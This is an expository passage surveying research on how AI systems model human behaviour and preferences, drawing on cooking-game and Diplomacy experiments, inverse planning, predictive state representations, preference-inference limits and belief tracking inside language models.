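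The guarantee in zero-sum games holds only for exact equilibrium strategies, which programs for large games merely approximate. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA needed no model of people to score 78% on average against top human players, after a correction for luck. But another program, trained specifically to exploit DORA, beat it about 90% of the time.

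### Cooking with a partner

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Serving the soup earns both cooks the same reward. The researchers collected 12 to 17 usable recordings of pairs of people playing in each of five kitchens. They trained a network on half of this data to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning.

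One agent then learned to cook with this network as its partner. A second agent learned by self-play, and a third learned alongside a population of other artificial agents. In the test, 60 people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens, and the agents' strategies stayed fixed. The agent trained with the human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant.

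The self-play agents failed in ways that resembled the corridor game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would wait for their partner to deliver soup from it while the partner was filling the other. Carroll and colleagues also checked how well each agent's strategy predicted what the human partners did. The self-play agents' strategies predicted this poorly, while the behaviour-cloning model predicted it reasonably well. This fits the explanation that an agent trained with copies of itself in effect uses itself as a model of people.

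A bad model of people can cancel the benefit of modelling them. In two kitchens, behaviour cloning produced a very poor model, and the agent trained with it did not perform as well there. In a separate simulation, a planning program with a correct model of its simulated human partner did better than a planner that assumed an ideal partner. When the researchers gave the program a model that differed from its partner, it got stuck in loops and lost that advantage.

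The benefit was also smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. Their participants learned which way an inflexible agent would carry its soup and stepped aside. If people adjust to the agent, the team can therefore score well even when the agent's model of people is poor.

Another possible explanation is that the behaviour-cloning partner was erratic, and that practising with any erratic partner makes an agent more robust. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because the agent that trained with a varied population still did badly. Later research gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, and reports that its own agent, which had trained on many ways of sharing the work, scored higher on average than an expert human partner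 did (p = 0.045). The result comes from one kitchen and is only narrowly significant, but it suggests that an agent can prepare for people by practising with enough different conventions.

Training an agent with varied partners helps only if their behaviour includes what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person who dislikes onions may want to make only tomato soup. An agent that had practised with many skilled partners ignored this preference and added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. None of its practice partners had preferred tomatoes, because onion soup earned more.

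A fixed strategy must cover every partner in advance. *CooT* (2025) instead aims for an agent that learns about its partner during play. Participants in its study again made onion soup, playing with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. Because each person played with several agents, it is easier to separate an agent's skill from its partner's than in the 2019 study, where each participant met only one type of agent.

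### Diplomacy without words

In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and winning without such help is almost impossible, although only one player can win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send each other messages.

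The method that produced superhuman play in two-player Diplomacy failed in the seven-player game. DORA, the program trained this way, did badly among players with different habits, and so did SearchBot, a program built on records of human games. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot scored 11%, below the one-seventh (14.3%) expected of an equally good player. A single SearchBot playing six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so DORA was not simply weak.

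Even two versions of DORA, trained with the same program from different random starting points, were incompatible. The researchers put one copy of each version among six copies of the other, and the lone copies scored 7.5% and 3.2%. A support order works only if it exactly matches the ally's move, so two players who have learned different habits can both try to cooperate and still fail. Self-play had produced at least two good ways of playing, both different from the way humans play.

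Starting from human data did not fix this by itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a program that began by imitating people and then improved through unrestricted self-play. As training continued, its strategy became worse at predicting human moves. Their own program, Diplodocus, penalises such drift throughout training. It treats each player as though they wanted to maximise

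expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's strategy, τ is what an imitation model trained on human games would do, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ. If the other players' strategies are held fixed, the best strategy gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

Suppose the imitation model gives a player an 80% chance of supporting an ally and a 20% chance of attacking them, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to that player. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 40%, and with λ = 0.01 an attack is almost certain. Lowering λ shifts the prediction from what people usually do towards what benefits them most. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of values of λ, because some people play more by habit than others. It uses a very small λ for its own moves, so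 that it can exploit its predictions.

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Every game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stays close to human play throughout training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
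| BRBot | Learns the best response to an imitation of humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, too large to rank Diplodocus against BRBot or the best humans. DORA scored about half as much as Diplodocus, a gap too large to be explained by chance alone. The three programs that learned from human games all outscored DORA, which did not, even though DORA used the same kind of search and had trained a great deal.

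### Cicero and negotiation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, a Meta program that played this version in 2022. Cicero combined a language model with the planning method of Diplodocus. Its developers had records of 125,261 online games, including almost 13 million messages.

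Cicero's imitation model based its predictions on the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own forces. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and stays to defend itself. If England agrees only on the condition that Cicero leaves two territories undefended, Cicero keeps its armies there because it calculates that leaving would make it too vulnerable.

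Cicero predicts a player's moves by combining what people usually do after a similar conversation with an estimate of whether the player would gain by doing something else. Pure imitation was too unreliable, because a model can pick up accidental correlations between what people write and how they move. No part of the program decides whether a message is a lie. Cicero makes a separate prediction for each player from the messages that player has exchanged with it, so it does not predict that a victim will defend against a plan that only Cicero and an ally have discussed.

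Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who were not told that they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This shows that a program with a good model of people can negotiate with them successfully, but not how much of the success came from that model, because no version of Cicero without it played in the league. The no-press tournament, where DORA provided the comparison, is better evidence of how much the model contributed.

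Cicero was built for one game, whereas language-model agents now work on many kinds of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) divides these agents' uses into assisting people and interacting with other agents. An assistant mostly shares its user's goal, while an agent negotiating with a supplier is in a situation closer to the puddle game. Neither has the protection of a two-player zero-sum game. Like Cicero, these agents start with a lot of human data, but the Diplomacy results suggest that this advantage could erode if later training rewards success without keeping the agent close to how people behave.

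Cicero also had an easier task in one respect. It considered how a message would affect the current turn's moves, but not how it would affect Cicero's relationship with another player over the rest of the game. A purchasing assistant that deals with the same reviewer for months has to consider those longer-term effects.

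## Whether a model of people must represent beliefs and desires

Neither the network that predicted human partners in Overcooked nor Diplodocus had a separate part for a person's beliefs, although most people would explain what a partner or an ally does by what they believe and want. Adding such a part might or might not improve the predictions.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

The strongest case for an explicit psychological model comes from inverse planning, which works out the goals that would make somebody's actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this with Bayes' rule:

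P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen an action. P(actions | goal) comes from a planning program, which assumes that people usually choose efficient means but sometimes make mistakes. It gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Diplodocus predicts players' moves with the same rule plus a factor for habit. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled so that the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

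Suppose someone is walking to A or B, both on the far side of a wall with a gap in it. Going round the end of the wall takes 12 steps to A and 16 to B. Going through the gap takes 13 steps to A and 12 to B. If each step lowers a route's utility by 1 and β is 0.5, a person heading for A goes round with a probability of 0.62, and a person heading for B with a probability of only 0.12. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, seeing the walker go round raises the probability of A to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.12), or 0.84. This inference depends on the route the walker could have taken but didn't, because without the gap everyone would have to go round and the probability of A would stay at 0.5.

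One short walk has produced a fairly confident conclusion, and the conclusion carries over to places where nobody has seen the walker before. To predict the next action, one averages over the possible goals:

P(next action | past actions) = sum over goals of P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions)

If the walker next starts midway between A and B and heads reliably for the goal, the chance of a turn towards A is 84%. A predictor that had learned only the habit "goes round the wall" could not predict which way the walker would turn. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inferred goals to predict behaviour in new situations and after the environment's constraints change.

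In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, 16 people watched animated dots, described as intelligent aliens, move through such mazes and rated which goal each one had. When a dot went round the wall instead of through a gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal. The best inverse-planning model, which allowed for occasional changes of goal, correlated with their ratings at 0.97. But a rule that used only the latest move, picking the object it led towards, reached 0.96.

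The gap widened when 23 people had to predict which of two paths an alien would take from a new starting point. Their answers correlated at 0.96 with a model in which aliens could make a deliberate stop on the way, and at 0.54 with an extended version of the simple rule. The correlation was −0.03 for a model that allowed only one fixed destination, so a psychological model with too narrow a range of goals did worse than a rule with no psychology.

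These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The researchers drew the aliens' paths themselves, so the observers' judgments could not be checked against the behaviour of an independent agent. The experiments are good evidence that people predict each other in roughly this way, but weaker evidence that a machine should do the same.

### Adding beliefs

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the method to people who can be wrong about the world. In one example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it, sees a Lebanese truck parked behind a building, and returns to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so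 a system that treats goals as the places people walk to could not reach this conclusion.

The full model jointly infers what the student sees, believes and wants. It is compared with three alternatives. In one, the student always knows where every truck is. In another, walking takes no effort. The third is a formula based only on the direction of movement. In a second experiment, participants had to use a walker's path to locate three food carts that only the walker could see. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

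| Model | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse even at inferring desires. The movement formula matched the full model at inferring beliefs, but it needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and another 48 for the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both. The comparison is somewhat biased towards inverse planning, because the researchers analysed only the 73 of 78 scenarios in the first experiment that made sense for a rational walker.

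The hidden carts also show that psychology is useful for more than predicting a person's behaviour. An assistant that sees a normally relaxed finance reviewer turn cautious could infer that the reviewer has read bad news about the budget, and adjust its own view of the budget.

A practical weakness of the method is that somebody has to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance, and a list made for food trucks doesn't work for a finance department. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a few candidate values for each mental variable and estimate the probabilities that link them. The program then applies Bayes' rule. If the answer remains uncertain, it adds another mental variable or includes earlier time steps, with a penalty for each extra variable. AutoToM achieved the best results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks. Engineers can read its named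 beliefs and goals, but the knowledge of how a person with those beliefs would act is implicit in the language model.

### Histories that lead to the same future

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) takes a very different approach, describing a system's state entirely through predictions about future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "submit a request and get an approval, then submit another and get a refusal". The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if one takes those actions. A set of predictions is a predictive state if it is enough to work out the prediction for every other test. If two histories give the same predictions for all tests, a predictor doesn't need to tell them apart.

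The paper illustrates this with a device that has five hidden positions in a row. A "float" button moves it one place left or right at random. A "reset" button sends it to the right-hand end and shows a 1 if it was already there, or a 0 if not. Just after a reset, pressing reset again always shows a 1. After one or two floats the chance of a 1 is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. Someone who knows the chance that reset would show a 1 now, and the chance after one more float, can make all later predictions without estimating where the device is.

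Littman and colleagues prove that any environment with a finite number of hidden states has a predictive representation with no more tests than hidden states. This result covers representations in which every other prediction is a weighted sum of the chosen ones. The device needs five tests in that form, and its two-test version requires a more complicated updating rule. If a person has a finite number of hidden mental states, a system can replace them with a list of predictions about behaviour that is no longer than the list of states, without losing accuracy. The theorem does not show that such a list is easy to learn from data, and the paper leaves the learning problem to future work.

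Now suppose a new finance reviewer is one of two equally common types. Lenient reviewers approve 90% of requests and strict ones approve 10%, each time independently. The first request gets through. A system that reasons about types concludes that the reviewer is lenient with a probability of 0.9, so the chance that the next request gets through is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A second system has no concept of a type. It has only counted, over many new reviewers, how often the second answer matched the first. Two answers from the same reviewer match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whether the reviewer is lenient or strict. The second system therefore also predicts approval with probability 0.82.

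With longer histories, the counting system has to keep track of a little more. All that matters is how many more approvals than refusals there have been:

| Approvals minus refusals | Chance that the reviewer is lenient | Chance of approval next |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

One approval and the series "approval, approval, refusal" both belong in the third row, so a predictor can treat them the same way. Each number in the last column also corresponds to exactly one number in the middle column, so a system that stores only 0.82 contains the information that the reviewer is probably lenient, even if no part of the system represents leniency.

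The two systems differ in how much they need to learn. The counter needs data on many reviewers, and unless it learns that only the difference matters, it needs separate data for every possible history. A system that starts with two types can handle a history that was not in its data, as long as the types are right. Inverse planning had the same advantage in the maze.

### Which distinctions a task requires

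The existence of a compact predictive state does not mean that a competent agent has one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses the case of hidden states, which Richens and colleagues had left open. It considers agents that may choose at random and need only do well on average.

The proof turns predictions into bets: the agent sees a history and a test, and bets on whether the test will succeed. Suppose the assistant bets on a new reviewer's second answer. Just before the bet, it always receives the same automatic message confirming that the request has arrived, so it can know the first answer only by remembering it. With that memory, it can win 82% of its bets. An assistant that has forgotten the first answer must bet the same way after an approval as after a refusal, and wins half the time whatever it does. Nayebi defines regret as the shortfall from the best possible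 win rate, as a fraction of that rate, so this assistant's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.82, or 0.39. Any assistant with a lower average regret must keep some trace of the first answer.

Nayebi proves this in general. If an agent's memory merges histories that call for opposite and confident bets, its average regret cannot fall below a certain level, which rises with how often such histories occur and how lopsided the bets are. The requirement nearly disappears when the types differ only slightly. If the two types approved 55% and 45% of requests, an agent that forgot the first answer would do only about 1% worse.

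An agent can have low regret on plain bets without accurate probabilities, because the right bet is the same whether the chance of approval is 0.6 or 0.82. To find the agent's estimate, one has to offer it a choice between betting on approval and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An assistant that prefers the bet to a 75% lottery but not to an 85% one puts the chance of approval between 75% and 85%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the theorem limits the typical error to 0.15.

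These results concern only the distinctions that the tasks test. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes states on which none of its goals depend. For example, an assistant that only ever buys from one supplier can have zero regret without distinguishing a reviewer who fears overspending from one who distrusts that supplier, as long as both respond alike. Once its tasks include a second supplier, the two reviewers will answer differently, and an assistant that treats them alike will start to lose bets.

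### Mental states that nobody labelled

A hidden mental state therefore matters to a predictor to the extent that it affects behaviour the predictor's tasks depend on. Beliefs often affect such behaviour. Suppose the company tops up the budget at noon and tells the reviewer by email. A reviewer who has read the email approves requests in the afternoon, while one who hasn't still refuses them. The budget is the same in both cases, so an assistant that tracks only the budget will predict badly. It also has to track whether the reviewer has opened the email. People would call that knowing what the reviewer believes, and a false-belief task tests the same distinction.

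A neural network can learn from behaviour alone to predict actions that depend on false beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what artificial agents in small grid worlds would do next. One part of the network summarised an agent's past episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third made the predictions. The designers called the first two summaries "character" and "mental state", but did not specify what they should contain. When some of the agents could see only part of their surroundings, the network's predictions came to reflect that an agent can act on outdated information, and it passed a version of a classic false-belief test. The researchers had to train it separately to report the agents' beliefs explicitly.

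The network also worked without assuming that agents are rational. It learned from a whole population what agents tend to do, then adjusted to each new one after a few observations. This gives it some of inverse planning's ability to learn about an individual from little data, but it first needs a great deal of data about others. The experiment shows that such learning is possible, but because the agents were simple programs, it does not show how well the method would work on people. Later experiments have found belief tracking inside language models trained on text.

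Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, replace beliefs and desires with something else. Much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and one can predict it without asking where the pedestrian is going. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs that could explain what a person has done so far. It then weighs them with the formula from inverse planning, with programs in place of goals:

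P(program | actions) ∝ P(actions | program) × P(program)

In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. Two programs remain plausible, one for tidying toys into the bedroom and one for placing them on chairs in the living room. After the robot puts the toy on a chair, the second program gets most of the weight and predicts the next moves.

ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than its competitors, which included behaviour cloning and AutoToM. It also predicted the moves of human players in a grid world about as accurately as other people did. Part of the comparison favoured ROTE, because the researchers had written programs to generate much of the grid-world behaviour. The competing methods also used small language models, which may have hurt AutoToM in particular because it uses a language model to estimate every probability. The first problem does not affect the result with human players,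 which suggests that a system can predict routine behaviour well without inferring beliefs.

ROTE may still have some psychology. A program that keeps fetching toys until every chair has one contains something very like a goal, and its internal variables can record what the robot has already found. Nayebi proves a result that helps explain why such different designs can end up so similar. If two agents have practically zero regret on the same family of bets, and their memories keep only the distinctions that the confident bets require, then their memory states match one to one. If one stored "believes the budget is empty" and the other stored an unlabelled number, a dictionary could map one to the other. Real systems store a lot that they don't need, so the match will be looser in practice.

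### Why behaviour does not determine what people want

Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour leave some questions about them unanswered. Suppose a reviewer approves half of the requests that include a second quote and half of those that don't. The reviewer might ignore quotes, approving every request on good days and none on bad days. Or the reviewer might insist on a second quote on some days, and on others find it fussy and approve only requests without one. If the days vary at random and nobody can tell them apart, both explanations give the same predictions. But if the reviewer refused a request without a second quote, adding one would have changed the outcome only under the second explanation. As Nayebi notes, knowing the probability of every outcome after every action is not generally enough to determine what would have happened if one had acted differently.

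*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

Now reverse both components. The opposite planner, written −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Applied to −R, it does what p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. Here are two possible reviewers of a request that has only one quote:

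| Response | Value to a thrifty reviewer | Value to a wasteful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | −1 | 1 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for a second quote | 1 | −1 |

The thrifty reviewer is rational and picks the response they value most, while the wasteful reviewer is perfectly irrational and always picks the one they value least. Both ask for a second quote, and both would respond the same way to every other request. More observations don't help to tell them apart. Even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the two explanations fit equally well.

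The formula for inverse planning has the same ambiguity. The probability of an option depends on β × value, so reversing the sign of both β and the value leaves the probability unchanged. The experiments with mazes and food trucks avoided the problem by assuming that β is positive, which means that people tend to do what they judge to be good for them.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. That method fails here because the reversed explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that the person values exactly the actions they take and so never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account must be longer, because it must also specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies.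 They acknowledge that an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to write it.

The absurd explanations are little use for prediction because they merely restate what the person does and offer no guidance in situations the restatement doesn't cover. The need to predict behaviour in new situations is therefore a reason to prefer an account with real goals, but not a reason to prefer R to −R, since both make the same predictions in those situations too.

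### What could settle it

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which desires are likely. The most direct solution is to build the same assumptions into a machine. This does not require treating everybody as rational. Some models infer a person's preferences together with a particular bias, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Others start with a nearly rational planner that adapts to the person's systematic errors.

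If a model treats all mistakes as random, a person who makes the same mistake every day will appear to want its result. An assistant with such a model might conclude that a reviewer who always forgets the year-end deadline dislikes year-end purchases. A helper that instead assumes nothing about how rational people are can't rule out that its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss.

Asking people what they want often works in practice, but speech is also behaviour. The wasteful reviewer, who is bad at getting what they want, would say "I want to save money" just as the thrifty one does. Taking the answer at face value requires the reasonable assumption that people generally know their own minds and say what they think. Even so, people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

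Evidence from inside a person could reveal more about her beliefs and desires than her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, one could see which calculation leads to the call. With a human brain, one would first have to identify which activity represents "chance of winning", which again requires some interpretation. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also distinguish the two explanations, but only if the observer already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she wants.

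Some philosophers would deny that there is anything left to discover. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational in light of them. On that view, the wasteful reviewer is not a rival hypothesis, because an interpretation that makes every action a mistake is a bad one. This removes the puzzle by making the assumption of rationality part of what "desire" means, but a machine would still need a source for that assumption, since it can't infer it from the behaviour alone.

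To predict behaviour, a system must therefore distinguish the circumstances in which people will act differently, including many that differ only in what somebody has seen or been told. It need not call any of this a belief, or decide whether a reviewer is trying to save money or trying to waste it and failing. A purchasing assistant whose only goal is to get its requests approved never has to settle that question, but an assistant meant to help the reviewer does, because it should save the company's money in the first case and spend as much as possible in the second.

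## How training on prediction produces a model of people

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict how each passage continues. They do not give it a list of the circumstances in which people act differently. At this stage, the model learns about people only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions.

### The log loss

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks which token actually follows and calculates the log loss:

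loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The loss is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this over a vast number of tokens.

Let p stand for the true probabilities of the next token, given the text so far, and q for the model's. The average loss has two parts:

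average loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that has the true probabilities. D(p, q) is the model's error, measured by the same divergence used to keep Diplodocus close to human play. The error is zero only if q equals p. Training can reduce the error but not the entropy.

Suppose the text is a record of decisions by new finance reviewers, again half of them lenient (90% approvals) and half strict (10%). The unavoidable loss depends on what the predictor has to go on:

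| Information about the reviewer | Average unavoidable loss per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 bit |
| One earlier answer | 0.68 bits |
| Two earlier answers | 0.59 bits |
| The reviewer's type | 0.47 bits |

After one approval, the true chance of another is 0.82. A model that ignores the first answer and keeps predicting 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, 0.32 bits more than if it predicted 0.82, so training pushes it to use that answer. Predicting 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.84 bits, while predicting 0.99 gives 1.21 bits, which is worse than ignoring the first answer. In Nayebi's plain bets, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.82 led to the same choice, but the log loss penalises every departure from the true probability.

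### Facts about the writer

The wording of a text depends partly on who wrote it, for whom, and in what situation. A surveyor and an estate agent describe the same damp cellar differently because they know different things and have different aims. An angry customer uses different words from a satisfied one, and most people write differently to a child than to a lawyer. A model can achieve a lower loss by inferring such facts from the earlier text whenever they change what is likely to come next. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene with friends in a bar, where "beer" and "wine" become more likely. A model that failed to infer the setting might give more probability to words about a restaurant meal.

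Learning a fact lowers a model's prediction loss only if the fact leaves a trace in the text. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) points out that speakers leave unsaid what the context already makes clear. For example, two colleagues who both know that the budget is spent may never mention it, so the emails a model is trained on may contain their refusals but not the reason for them.

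Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models learn to model agents. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write words that carry it out. The model receives only the words, but the earlier words are evidence of the writer's beliefs and desires, which influence the later words. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone with this unusual belief would say. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models produce.

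Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text without telling it who wrote each article. A simple linear formula applied to the network's internal activity at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy.

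That accuracy is about the best any reader could achieve, if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. An author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the first five statements from the same set, which limits the best possible accuracy to about 98%. The network also used this information about the author. When Andreas set its initial internal state to the average for articles by A-believers, it produced text consistent with an A-believer 89% of the time.

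Andreas reports similar evidence from real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing this unit at an extreme value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In another experiment, researchers asked language models questions that people on the internet often get wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

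The first result is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed something inside the network and its output changed accordingly. The second shows that a description of the writer affects the answers, but not that the model represents a desire to be truthful. Andreas acknowledges that such experiments reveal only narrow parts of an agent's state, each useful for a specific task, and that the models of the time often failed to keep a writer consistent. One model wrote a narrator who said they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then said she always made it for them when they were a child.

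### Shallow patterns

Much text is predictable without any idea of who wrote it. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. The method takes each token that a language model predicts correctly and confidently, and finds the shortest stretch of text immediately before it that is enough for the same prediction. If the three words before a token in an email are enough, predicting it doesn't require anything the writer revealed earlier.

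The reviewer example shows how little modelling a writer can improve prediction. If a reply has 30 tokens and only one depends on the reviewer's type, using the previous answer saves 0.32 bits on that token, or about 0.01 bits per token averaged over the reply. A model can gain more at first by learning grammar and stock phrases. It may even be able to predict the decision from a surface cue, because a reply that begins with "Unfortunately" is probably a refusal, whoever wrote it.

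The log loss also does not favour psychology over other ways of making the same prediction. The system that counts how often a reviewer's answers matched has the same loss, 0.68 bits, as the one that reasons about lenient and strict types. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a predictive state is enough for a language model to make the best possible next-token prediction. The argument from the loss therefore shows that training rewards information about people, but only experiments can show how much of it a network learns and in what form.

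### Networks that track hidden states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether next-token prediction makes a network keep track of something it never observes. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial sources with a few hidden states. Because they knew each source's rules, they could calculate the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after every sequence. They found that a linear formula could recover these probabilities from the network's internal activity. When they shuffled the probabilities so that each set was paired with the wrong sequence, the same method failed to recover them.

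One of the sources produces two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. Once the position in this cycle is known, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But a predictor must retain information about the first bit to predict the third. If the network stored only its next-token prediction, it would lose such information. Instead, the distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

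The same reasoning applies to people. Signs of annoyance in the first line of an email may not affect the next word, but they can make a refusal more likely two paragraphs later. Even training one token at a time therefore favours a model that retains this information. The experiment involved no people, however, and its sources were far simpler than language.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brings the test closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the program occasionally switched from one to a neighbouring one. The documents looked like ordinary text. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller transformer on the documents alone. A linear formula could identify the current direction from the new model's internal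 activity 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of how the text was generated.

A comparison model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, still reached about 52% on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and only a small part from learning how one direction follows another. The signal was at most about 0.14 bits of evidence per token, so a network can detect a hidden influence even when it is weak.

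### Learning from behaviour

Rabinowitz and colleagues used a neural network to predict the behaviour of artificial agents in grid worlds. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose its moves at random with its own fixed probabilities. After the network had seen one or five of an agent's moves, its predictions of the next move nearly matched those calculated exactly with Bayes' rule, although nobody had programmed the rule into it.

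In another experiment, most agents had a favourite object, but a fifth of them were penalised so heavily for each step that they usually went to the nearest one. After an agent took a long detour to an object, the network predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from any starting point. Its predictions were less certain after an agent took the nearest object. Some agents without a memory explored by following the wall on their left and others the wall on their right. The network sorted them into two groups, although its designers had not known about this difference.

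The network also learned that agents act on outdated information, even when its training data contained no cases of objects moving while an agent couldn't see them. The data showed only the ordinary behaviour of agents with a limited view. This is good evidence that such behaviour can teach a network about false beliefs, but this network received the whole grid as input, whereas a language model has only what the text reveals.

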